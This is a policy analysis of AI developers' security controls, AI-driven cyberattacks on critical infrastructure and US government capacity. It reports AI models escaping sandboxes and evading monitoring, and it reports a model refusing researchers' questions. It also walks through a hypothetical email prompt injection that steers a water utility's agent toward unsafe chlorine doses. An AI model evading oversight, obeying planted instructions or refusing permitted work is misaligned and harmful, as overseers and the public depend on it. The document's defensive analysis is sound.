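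Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents it disclosed in July. This is true in the narrow sense that a tester had left the connection open and no model had to break out of Anthropic's network. But Anthropic had supplied the models and chosen the tester, and zero trust requires checks on partners too. In a letter to the company, published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress note that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. The members doubt that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents, and the August post does not resolve that doubt for the period before the review.

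Anthropic has yet to carry out much of its plan. By 1 January 2027 it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. By 1 July 2027 it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements that it has not published in full. In May it doubted that networks cut off from the outside would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

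### Do these controls amount to zero trust?

OpenAI's May framework and its posts of 18 August and 1 September never use the term "zero trust", and neither does Anthropic's August post. OpenAI's full Preparedness Framework of 2025 did list zero trust principles among security controls. The table compares the two companies' controls, which matter more than the label. In the table, "Not stated" refers only to OpenAI's May framework and those two posts, and to Anthropic's August post and roadmap.

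| Control | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Individual identity | Research jobs: described in detail. People: stated without detail. Each agent: not stated | Internal services: stated without detail. Each agent: not stated |
| Least privilege | Stated without detail | Stated without detail |
| Two-person approval for access to weights | Stated without detail | Stated without detail, in 2025 |
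| Limits on outgoing traffic | Described in detail for training | Clusters: stated without detail. Cyber evaluations: described in detail |
| Separate research environments | Described in detail | Stated without detail |
| Independent logging | Stated without detail; tamper-proof transcripts recommended in September | Central records are a goal for 2027 |
| Outside audit | Stated without detail | Stated without detail, on its website for customers |

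Both companies now describe the network side of zero trust fairly well. They assume that something hostile, possibly their own model, may already be inside the network, and they limit where it can go. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI as saying that the boundary around an agent has to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it".

It is harder to judge whether the developers meet zero trust's identity requirements. Zero trust requires a decision about each request, based on who or what is making it and what it is for. Control Room comes closest, but its ID belongs to a job, and one job may involve many agents. If two agents under the same ID use the same account to reach a database, the job ID can't show which of them deleted a file. In May, the six agencies recommended a separate identity for every agent. OpenAI or Anthropic may well have such identities,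 but their public documents don't establish this. On the published evidence, both companies apply important parts of zero trust, but it is too early to say that either meets the full definition.

### Who has checked any of it?

OpenAI reports that it has had SOC 2 Type II audits and holds ISO 27001 certification. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm tests whether the controls a company describes worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certifies that a company manages information security systematically. Both are useful, and customers often ask for them. But a company has a large say in which systems an audit covers, and OpenAI doesn't state in its framework whether the auditors examined the research clusters. OpenAI had already listed the audits and the certification in May, and they didn't prevent the trouble in July.

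Non-profit evaluators have reviewed individual incidents. METR and Redwood Research examined one week of the Hugging Face case, and Anthropic planned a METR review of its own case. An incident review covers what went wrong on one route, whereas an audit of the whole company would also cover routes that nobody has used yet.

The published work that US and British government testers did with Anthropic covered the filters that stop misuse, not the company's own network. OpenAI has released no independent test results for Control Room.

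None of the OpenAI and Anthropic documents compared above mentions an inspection of the company's internal security by CISA, the NSA or the UK's NCSC. An inspection may still have taken place, since both the agency and the developer would have good reason to keep quiet about any weakness it found. The White House directed AI companies to secure their systems after Anthropic reported that its model had acted on outside organisations, including some US government websites, but the directive doesn't show whether any company has complied.

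A company can be wrong about its own controls for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but that they did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. These filters guard against misuse rather than theft, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapse. For eleven months, though, anyone who relied on the company's general description of its safeguards would have been misled about those conversations.

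### Secrecy or a confidential check?

Anthropic removes parts of its roadmap before publication, partly to avoid giving attackers too much information about its protections. This is reasonable, because attackers who know which actions trigger an alarm can avoid them, and a list of planned improvements reveals current gaps. Unlike most companies, AI developers also risk having a public description of a monitor end up in the training data of the model it is supposed to watch.

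These reasons for secrecy apply to details. An attacker would learn almost nothing from hearing that an outside firm tested the weight storage in October and found two-person approval working. Anthropic already gives the complete roadmap to all of its full-time employees, so it could probably trust a few inspectors bound by confidentiality with it too.

Suppose a developer claims that two people approve every access to its model weights, but one access in twenty has only one approver. An inspector who picks ten accesses at random from the log has about a 40% chance of finding at least one violation. With 60 accesses, the chance is about 95%, because 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. The inspector could do this in a few days and publish the result in one sentence. This check works only if the log is complete, so the inspector would also have to make a test access and see whether it appears in the log.

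Inspectors would have to check the research systems often, or work inside the company, because researchers change those environments constantly. A sandbox that was secure at one inspection may be insecure a month later. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information. It has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support this, including who would pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

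It isn't obvious who should do the work. The NSA and CISA know how state hackers operate, but a developer with foreign customers may hesitate to show an intelligence agency where its defences are weak. Audit firms have more experience with accounts and logs than with agents that look for security holes. METR knows agents well but would need security specialists for the rest. A mixed team seems most sensible. This approach worked for CAISI, which combined expertise in agents and security to break ChatGPT Agent.

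Developers have their own reason to want such checks. On 1 December, OpenAI proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, though it left open who would enforce this and what role governments would have. It complained that it had weakened its competitive position by pausing its training, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. A confidential inspector could have told OpenAI whether they did, without revealing how any rival's defences worked.

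## How does the cooperation protect critical infrastructure from AI-driven attacks?

Infrastructure operators face two dangers from AI agents. Hackers use agents to break into power companies, hospitals and water utilities. Operators also install agents of their own, which may make mistakes or obey an attacker's hidden instructions. To help defend against hackers, developers and agencies have provided threat reports, warnings and early access to strong models. For operators' own agents, the agencies have written guides to zero trust and to the use of AI in industrial plants. A large bank can use these resources more easily than a small water company.

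### Attack software that anyone can download

An **agentic offensive framework** (AOF) is software that uses AI agents to automate stages of a cyberattack. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agents choose and run the commands with little further help. Several AOFs started as tools for penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses.

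The best-known tool for AI-driven attacks is ARTEX, which a developer using the name "Autumn-27" released in July 2026. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a warning issued on 13 November, hackers were using it by August against targets including energy and health care. It lets people with little technical skill run several complicated attacks at once. The developer took down the original on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version are still in circulation.

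CISA has responded to "numerous incidents" involving agentic offensive frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations, according to its 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). It has not said how many. A spokesperson declined to tell Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, how many federal agencies the attackers had breached. Italy and Switzerland had warned of autonomous attacks on their critical infrastructure a few days earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026).

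Researchers have counted installations of the software, which is easier than counting attacks. The FBI mentions more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet. The security company Infrawatch found AOFs of all kinds on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some of these machines presumably belong to honest testers, and the counts exclude installations hidden behind firewalls.

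In November, the FBI's warning came out in the same week as a Microsoft 365 outage and a rare nationwide halt to American flights, and major banks had problems a few days later. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reported on 17 November that no evidence had emerged linking any of these outages to ARTEX.

### The ConnectWise attack

ConnectWise sells software that IT companies use to look after their customers' computers. In October 2026, a hacking group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state obtained credentials belonging to several ConnectWise cloud applications. It then used ARTEX to try to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, Microsoft's term for each customer organisation's own area in its cloud. In some of its attacks, the group went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Greig reports that Canadian officials dealt with incidents that moved just as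 fast.

The FBI wrote on 13 November that the compromise "enabled access to" 2,250 tenants. But its later statement, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks*, described "attempted authentication", which matches Microsoft's account. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the security firm Huntress saw successful sign-ins at more than 300 tenants. Huntress may not have seen every victim, so nobody outside the investigation knows how many tenants the attackers accessed.

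The same group also tried to guess passwords, making more than 151,000 attempts on 327 accounts at eight organisations, at a peak rate of 2,900 a minute. Every attempt failed, because the system locked the accounts in almost 98% of cases and the guesses were wrong in the rest.

The stolen application credentials worked much better. When an employee signs in, the system can require a second proof of identity through their phone, but a program can't complete that check. The agents used four application credentials to sign in more than 200 times in under four minutes. In one tenant, Huntress saw an application give itself the top administrator role, and the intruders left behind new credentials that would have been valid until 2028.

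### If the attacks are faster but not new, which defences still work?

CISA's central claim is that AOFs let attackers work faster, hit more organisations and try more ways in, but do not change the methods they use or the weaknesses they target. If that is right, a defence should be judged mainly by whether it depends on a person reacting in time. An account lock blocks repeated password guesses automatically, however many there are, while an alarm helps only if someone acts on it quickly enough.

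| What CISA recommends | Does it need a quick human reaction? | Value against a faster attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Taking systems off the internet | No | Unchanged, since the attacker can't reach them directly |
| Multi-factor authentication that resists phishing | No | Unchanged for people, but it doesn't cover programs' credentials |
| Least privilege for people and programs | No | Limits what a stolen credential can open |
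| Dividing the network into segments | No | Limits how far the attacker gets from the first machine |
| Prompt patching | Somewhat | Lower, because there is less time to install the update |
| Logs and alerts | Yes | Lower, unless an alert triggers an action |
| Incident response plans | Yes | Depends on which actions staff may take without asking |

The first four rows are at or near the core of zero trust, though CISA's alert doesn't use the term. In advice published on 24 November, the British NCSC explicitly recommends zero trust principles such as least privilege and assuming that an intruder is already inside.

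The sign-ins at ConnectWise's customers show how little time the lower rows leave. Two hundred sign-ins in four minutes is 50 a minute. If each one had reached a different customer, the agents could have gone through 2,250 tenants in

2,250 ÷ 50 = 45 minutes.

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that an alert can arrive within seconds, but the decision to take a live system offline can still take an hour. An attacker at this speed would finish 15 minutes before that decision, and a faster alert would save only a few seconds.

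For this reason, CISA tells organisations to decide in advance who may take which containment actions, and to test them. The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) also suggests automating some of these actions, such as disconnecting a machine or revoking a credential.

AI agents increase the number of likely targets as well as the speed of attacks. Roth argues that skilled hackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and left everyone else to crude automated scans. Agents cost so little to run that attackers can use them to study every forgotten website and old supplier portal. By this argument, a water company with 5,000 customers can no longer hope to be overlooked. Roth recommends removing every service and outside connection that nobody can justify, a step that comes before using zero trust to restrict who may use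 a connection.

### Is CISA right that the methods are the same?

Most of the evidence supports CISA. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, the NCSC's annual review found that none of the AI use the agency had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. But the NCSC's review covers the year to 31 August 2026, and hackers started using ARTEX around the end of that period.

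The NCSC's more recent advice, from November, reaches a similar conclusion. The agency says the frameworks succeed mostly through default or leaked passwords, careless configuration and weak interfaces between programs.

In at least one case, the usual advice to install updates promptly may not have helped. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers breaking into Asian universities had used another framework, Cairn, to find what may have been a previously unknown software flaw. Skilled people have always looked for such flaws, but no patch exists for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.

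CISA's claim may also soon be outdated. Attackers mostly run these frameworks on cheap models, but OpenAI's strongest models have already broken into Zero Energy, the hardened test network. If models this capable become cheap, more attackers will be able to find unpatched flaws.

CISA refers organisations to its Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on prioritising security updates by risk. Utilities may follow it, but only federal civilian agencies have to. Ranking updates makes sense for anyone who can't install them all at once. For example, a flaw in an internet-facing login page should be fixed before the same flaw on an isolated printer. Where an organisation can't patch quickly, CISA suggests removing the system or protecting it in some other way. Updates don't fix leaked passwords, though, which the NCSC's list of common causes suggests are a large part of the problem.

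### Why can't defenders automate as freely?

In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, calls it an "inconvenient truth" that AI-driven attacks will grow while automated defence may struggle to keep up. An attacker loses little by accidentally breaking something, but a defender who does so could stop a hospital's records system.

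The NCSC therefore proposes to rate each defensive action by the harm it could do and to automate the least risky ones first. These are often tasks in which an agent advises a person but changes nothing itself. Chismon admits that more research is needed to prove that actions that seem harmless really are. For example, closing an unused network connection looks safe, but the organisation has to know that nobody uses it.

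The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that the hardest gaps are in how organisations work. It based this partly on a private briefing with more than 800 security chiefs, some of whom had already suffered AI-driven attacks. Its draft paper mentions approval chains that need a human signature and buying processes that can't adopt a new defence within two to four weeks. Better models would not solve these problems because they aren't technical.

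### Zero trust in a plant that cannot stop

Automatic defence is even riskier in operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment. Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate warned in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure* that automatic repairs could interrupt a military base's supply of clean water. Old equipment also often lacks the computing power to run security software. Another speaker at the same event described attacks on water systems across the American Midwest during the summer, which she said were attributed to Iran, but she did not say whether they involved AI.

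CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), the guide of 29 April, deals with this conflict. Its authors want operators to keep the main ideas of zero trust but to apply them around the old equipment when they can't apply them inside it. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* summarises the recommendations, and the most useful for a plant are these:

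- **Passive inventory.** The operator finds out what equipment it has by listening to network traffic. Actively probing an old controller could upset it.
- **Zones and conduits.** A zone is a group of machines with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path between two zones. An intruder in the billing office then has to get through a conduit to reach the pumps.
- **Jump hosts.** Staff or contractors who work remotely first log in to a guarded computer, using a second proof of identity, and reach the plant only from there.
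- **Compensating controls.** If a device can't check passwords or keep logs, something next to it does so instead.

CISA also stresses the supply chain, since equipment may arrive with weaknesses that the buyer can't remove. The NSA followed on 8 October with a shorter paper on zero trust in operational technology (OT), which is mainly for defence systems but also addresses infrastructure operators, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*.

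ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that the NSA's paper warns of both adversaries who use AI to speed up their campaigns and new risks that organisations create when they put AI into their own plants. American and allied agencies had already published guidance on the second problem in December 2025, warning that AI tools give attackers new ways into OT. Their principles for operators are to understand AI's particular risks, check that a proposed use in OT is justified, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safes in place.

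### The agent at the waterworks

The water utility from the earlier examples shows how the two sets of guidance fit together. The design below is one possible interpretation of that guidance, and its figures are invented.

One of the utility's controllers sets how much chlorine goes into the water. It is 20 years old and carries out any correctly formatted command, because it can't check who sent the command. On a flat network, where office computers can reach the controller, an attacker who broke into one of them could raise the chlorine to a poisonous level.

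The utility puts the controller, its pump and its sensors into their own zone with a single conduit. A gateway on the conduit makes the checks that the controller can't. It lets only the operators' console change the dose, and only to values between 1 and 3 milligrams per litre. The utility first runs the gateway in a mode that only records what it would block, as one speaker in MeriTalk's report advises, because a wrong rule could lock out the operators mid-shift.

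The zone also contains a safety device that measures the chlorine and stops the dosing pump if the level rises above 4 milligrams. This device must never wait for the gateway, because a zero trust gateway normally refuses every request when it loses contact with the system that makes its decisions. Such a refusal is right for a database but could kill people if it blocked a safety signal. The utility therefore connects the safety device to the pump with a dedicated wire inside the zone and lets staff work the pump by hand. This requires some implicit trust, so the utility compensates by locking the door and keeping a list of who has the key.

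The utility now wants its maintenance agent to help with the chlorine. The agent could be useful because it can compare the sensor readings with the weather and the state of the river. It doesn't need access to the controller to do this. Every minute, the zone sends a copy of its readings to a database on the office side, where the agent can read them. The agent has no account on the gateway, so it can't send a command. When it recommends a higher dose, an operator tests a water sample before changing anything.

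Suppose a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction for the agent to raise the dose to 30 milligrams. The agent may recommend that dose, and a tired operator may enter it. The gateway would reject the value. If the gateway also failed, the safety device would stop the pump.

A less extreme false recommendation is more dangerous. After heavy rain the water may need 2.5 milligrams of chlorine, and the agent recommends 1. That is within the limits, so the gateway accepts it and the safety device detects no problem, but too little chlorine can leave germs in the water. Read-only access stops the agent from acting, but it can still influence the operator, and only the operator's own test would catch the mistake. The utility loses this last control if operators stop testing because the agent has been right for six months.

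The same layout helps against an outside attacker. Suppose an AOF steals a contractor's access at night and sends a burst of commands towards the plant. The utility can let the gateway close the conduit automatically, because the plant can run for a while without the office. The agent loses its readings, which harms nobody. Stopping the pumps automatically would be far riskier, since the town would lose its water. The utility has to practise running the plant with the conduit closed, and somebody has to live close enough to drive there at night.

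This also partly settles whether the utility can use an agent near its pumps, which it could not tell from the six agencies' May guidance. Letting an agent read a copy of the data is fairly low-risk, but letting it set the dose is not.

### What developers see that agencies don't

Developers' first contribution is information. Microsoft published its findings on the ConnectWise attack on 21 October. The FBI issued a warning 23 days later, and CISA issued an alert after 40 days that refers readers to reports by Microsoft and Google. The agencies were therefore partly passing on what companies had already published. But only CISA could confirm that it had dealt with such attacks at federal agencies and infrastructure organisations, and an FBI warning may reach utility managers who don't read Microsoft's blog.

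Microsoft, Google and Amazon see attacks largely because they run cloud services. Microsoft could count the failed passwords because the attackers were trying to log in to its systems. A company that sells access to a model can see what its customers ask the model to do. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted a Chinese espionage campaign that used its model. Agents carried out 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at fewer than seven decision points, according to TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, an opinion piece by an executive of the software company GitLab.

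When a developer finds a hacker among its customers, it can ban the account. This stops the attack for as long as the hacker needs that model and can't open another account. ARTEX makes switching models easy because it has no model of its own and works with almost any. The FBI found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek dominate among attackers, who like their low price and apparent lack of safeguards. American developers don't see attackers' conversations with DeepSeek's models and can't ban a hacker from a model he runs on his own computer.

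Hackers still sometimes use American models. The security company CrowdStrike alleges that the suspect in attacks on South Korean financial institutions combined ARTEX with Anthropic's coding agent. The attacks exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.

Bans work even less well when attackers use stolen accounts. Amazon set up decoy systems that recorded ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the largest campaign was stealing the keys that customers use to pay for AI models. The attackers used the stolen keys to pay for agents that searched for more keys. If a developer cancels a stolen key, the honest customer also loses access, and the thief has other keys. Short-lived keys tied to the customer's own machines would probably help more than bans, and using them is standard zero trust advice.

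### Who got the strongest models, and when?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in nearly every operating system during testing. It withheld the model from the public but gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws before hackers had a similar model. Anthropic also briefed CISA and NIST, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*.

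The timing was poor because the government was in a legal fight with Anthropic, which it had designated a supply chain risk. Several people declined to discuss Mythos with Axios because of the dispute. CISA, which would normally help connect a developer with utilities, was also losing funding and staff.

| When | Who | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Technology and cybersecurity companies that Anthropic chose | Access to Mythos Preview |
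| April 2026 | CISA and NIST | A briefing from Anthropic |
| April 2026 | US Treasury | It was seeking access |
| By May 2026 | "United States government", with no agency named | A place among the preview partners |
| June 2026 | Federal agencies | A promise from CISA of access to an unnamed AI platform within days |
| June 2026 | State and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities | An order telling agencies to help them get security tools |

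The May entry comes from iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, which also names Microsoft, Apple and Amazon as partners. The two June entries come from Cybersecurity Dive, and both describe plans. CISA's acting director did not say which model the platform would offer. The June executive order mentions the most capable models only "where appropriate", so a rural hospital might get a scanning service without access to a frontier model.

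Few of the organisations confirmed to have access work in infrastructure. Axios found that companies specialising in protecting industrial systems did not seem to have a strong presence in the first group, and that some were asking to join. The choice is understandable, because fixing an operating system protects everyone who installs the fix, including utilities. But the firms on the list know much less about a 20-year-old chlorine controller than about Windows or an iPhone.

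OpenAI said in September that it would use its Daybreak programme to widen access to its Astra model and loosen the model's cyber safeguards for approved users. As with Glasswing, the developer decides which defenders to trust.

It is hard to judge how much these programmes have fixed. Finding flaws in nearly every operating system is impressive, but Axios does not report how many of those flaws the makers had repaired. Finding a flaw does not protect a water utility until someone patches it. The number of repairs installed at power plants and hospitals would be a much better measure than the number of flaws found, but it is the hardest to collect.

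### Do small operators benefit?

Infrastructure operators benefit indirectly and often late. If a partner finds a flaw in a common operating system, the maker publishes an update that even the smallest utility can install for free. An office may install it on its computers overnight. Updating the computers in a plant takes much longer, as Chris Grove of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Axios.

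If the waterworks can install updates only during two planned shutdowns a year, six months apart, an update released at a random time waits three months on average. Some attackers need only three hours to exploit the flaw it fixes. The update itself can help them, because a skilled person can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expects a "patch wave" as AI uncovers years of neglected flaws, and he advises organisations to start with the equipment at the edge of their networks. Organisations that can keep up with more updates, such as a bank with a large security team, benefit first, although they needed the help least. For a utility with one technician, a successful Project Glasswing could mean more work and, for some months, more exposure. The updates are probably still worth having, since hackers would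 find many of the same flaws sooner or later.

The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-enabled defence, while those with old technology fall behind and become more attractive targets. The British government has set up a £2.4 million fund that pays 75% of the cost of a new basic security certificate for small businesses. The fund is sensible help with passwords and updates, but it is much too small to replace old controllers.

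WaterISAC, the American water sector's information-sharing body, passed the OT guide on to utilities in a notice, *CISA Guidance* (2026), only one day after CISA published it. But the guide is 28 pages long, and a small utility may have nobody with the time to rebuild its network to follow it.

Organisations without their own security staff usually hire an outside provider. The Legal 500's article recommends that they consider doing so, and most small utilities may have no realistic alternative. But the ConnectWise attack went through this kind of company. ConnectWise itself wrote that IT service providers are "a path into every client they serve", in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft*. A utility that hires a provider should therefore give it access to one zone at a time, through a jump host, and be able to end the session immediately.

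Help after an attack is also getting scarce. Incident response firms told Reuters at the end of November that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. A utility that waits until the day of an attack to look for a firm may find that larger customers have already booked it. An hour spent talking through a hypothetical attack would show a utility whom it has to call.

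### How wide should access be?

The case for giving more defenders access to strong models has improved since April. The Australian Signals Directorate reported that researchers had used cheap, openly available models to find many of the same flaws as Mythos. The agency no longer considers it safe to assume that hostile actors are many months behind the best models. Withholding Mythos from a hospital's security team doesn't protect anyone if attackers can already find the flaws.

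ARTEX shows that security tools can also help attackers. Its developer says he meant it for authorised testing, but criminals were using it within about a month of its release. The comparison with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models isn't perfect, because anyone could copy ARTEX, so taking it down on 8 October changed little. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models on their own computers, so they can check who a customer is, watch what the customer does and withdraw access the same day.

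Developers can give defenders access to models with fewer safeguards only if the people using that access are the people they approved. Amazon's decoys showed that thieves are already looking for AI keys, and a key to one of these models would be worth more to them than an ordinary one. If developers gave such keys to 1,000 small utilities, and each had a 1% chance of having its key stolen in a year, they should expect ten thefts a year. With 20 well-protected security firms, each with the same chance, they should expect one theft in five years.

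Those 20 firms could still serve all 1,000 utilities by scanning their systems and telling them what to repair. The companies that make pumps and controllers could also serve them, because they can repair a flaw once for every customer. Adding both groups to Glasswing and Daybreak would help a small waterworks more than giving it its own login, because its technician needs a tested repair more than another list of flaws. However, the utility would depend on yet another outside company, and after ConnectWise it has good reason to ask how that company stores its keys.

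## What limits the cooperation, and would binding rules do better?

Government agencies have too few people for the cooperation they have taken on, and the Pentagon is in court with one of the leading developers. Companies also worry about who else might see what they tell the government. Binding rules would probably have led to earlier warnings for some victims of the 2026 incidents. They would have done less to keep the agents in their sandboxes, and the same short-staffed agencies would have had to enforce them.

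### CISA's lost staff and missing director

In May 2026, CISA had roughly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, and the Trump administration had proposed cutting its budget by hundreds of millions of dollars, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*. Don Bacon, a Republican who chairs a House subcommittee on military cyber policy, said the administration had weakened the agency because it didn't realise what CISA contributes to defence. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, pointed out that small utilities and local governments often can't withstand attacks by a foreign state alone and depend on CISA's help.

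SC Media's *Experts* reports that by June 2025 infrastructure operators were talking to the government much less, after the Department of Homeland Security abolished an advisory council for such contacts, and that the telecommunications sector had suspended projects. The security chief of Health-ISAC, through which hospitals share warnings, said alerts from the FBI and CISA were coming more slowly. Late alerts do more harm now that some intrusions take less than three hours.

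CISA also lacked a permanent director. By April 2026 the president's nominee had been waiting for Senate confirmation for more than a year, Axios reported. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, security chief at the software company Palantir. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that House members also proposed closer coordination between CISA and technology providers that month. One of their bills would set up a pilot programme to recruit AI specialists for the agency.

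In MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense*, Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, describes a planned group of agencies and infrastructure operators that would write joint plans for recovering quickly from attacks. Recovery is a realistic aim, since nobody can prevent every intrusion. But CISA needs staff who know each sector well enough to write its plan, and it has lost many of the people who might have done so.

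### A task force without CISA?

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure organisations, AI firms and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). CISA usually does much of this work, but the announcement did not mention the agency. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that public accounts of the task force still did not mention CISA a month later. Experts told Geller that without CISA the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators.

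Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, told Axios in April that meetings with industry are usually a waste of time unless staff turn the results into policy and ask operators how the policy would work in practice. A task force can easily invite the heads of a few large banks to Washington, but finding out what 1,000 small waterworks can install is much harder, and CISA is the civilian agency with that job.

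CISA may have a part in the work even though public accounts of it don't mention the agency. CISA helped write the October practices on agent incidents, and the June executive order gave it a role in designing tests of frontier models. In Hendrix's (2026) *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, a transcript of a June hearing, Republican chairman Andy Ogles says his subcommittee will watch how CISA turns early access to models into practical guidance for operators. But the executive order assigned a new group for sharing software vulnerabilities to the Treasury, the National Cyber Director, the Defense Department and the NSA, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

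The administration says the task force is making progress. According to a spokesperson quoted in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, its members met on 12 November and discussed how to encourage critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks. They also heard about work on national standards for developers' incident reports. The task force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days of its creation, around 1 February 2027.

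### The testing centre's workload

CAISSI, the testing centre at NIST, has a budget of $10 million a year. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had escaped sandboxes, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things. They asked the administration to give CAISSI the money and expertise to keep up (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

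Gold reports shortages of both staff and computing power, and staff must be the bigger problem for some tests. Twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra against the British institute's hardened network cost about $5,000 at the institute's median of $429 a run, or 0.05% of CAISSI's annual budget. But skilled people first had to build that network. Other tests, which involve hundreds of thousands of attempts, need far more computing power.

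The senators want the Energy Department, its National Laboratories and qualified private testers to share the work. At a July hearing reported in EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University supported a government role in testing because the government already employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts. Those experts would help most with biological and nuclear risks. CAISSI would still need people who understand both agents and network security, whom developers also want to hire.

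### The Anthropic designation

The government's dispute with Anthropic began over the military's use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

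Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal judge in California struck one down as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements on AI policy. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law behind the first designation requires a bad motive on the supplier's part, while the law behind the second, as the majority read it, does not. The court found it reasonable for the department to fear that Claude might refuse to work during an operation and cost lives. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency.

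On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) expected the court to take the case because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until Anthropic wins, federal contractors that rely on its models face legal risk and disruption, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

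The administration has not softened its position. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that weapons developers are part of the department's supply chain and can't depend on software whose terms prohibit weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A military may reasonably avoid a tool that could refuse an order in battle, but it could do so by buying another company's model. The designation goes further by restricting what other companies may use in their work for the department.

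The ruling could make developers less candid about security. If a supplier can be a risk without bad intent, a developer that admits its model behaves unpredictably gives the government evidence for a designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the judges counted Anthropic's ability to send software updates as a way to influence the model, but developers use updates to fix the flaws that government testers find. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials warned the court in October that the decision could discourage developers from adopting safeguards.

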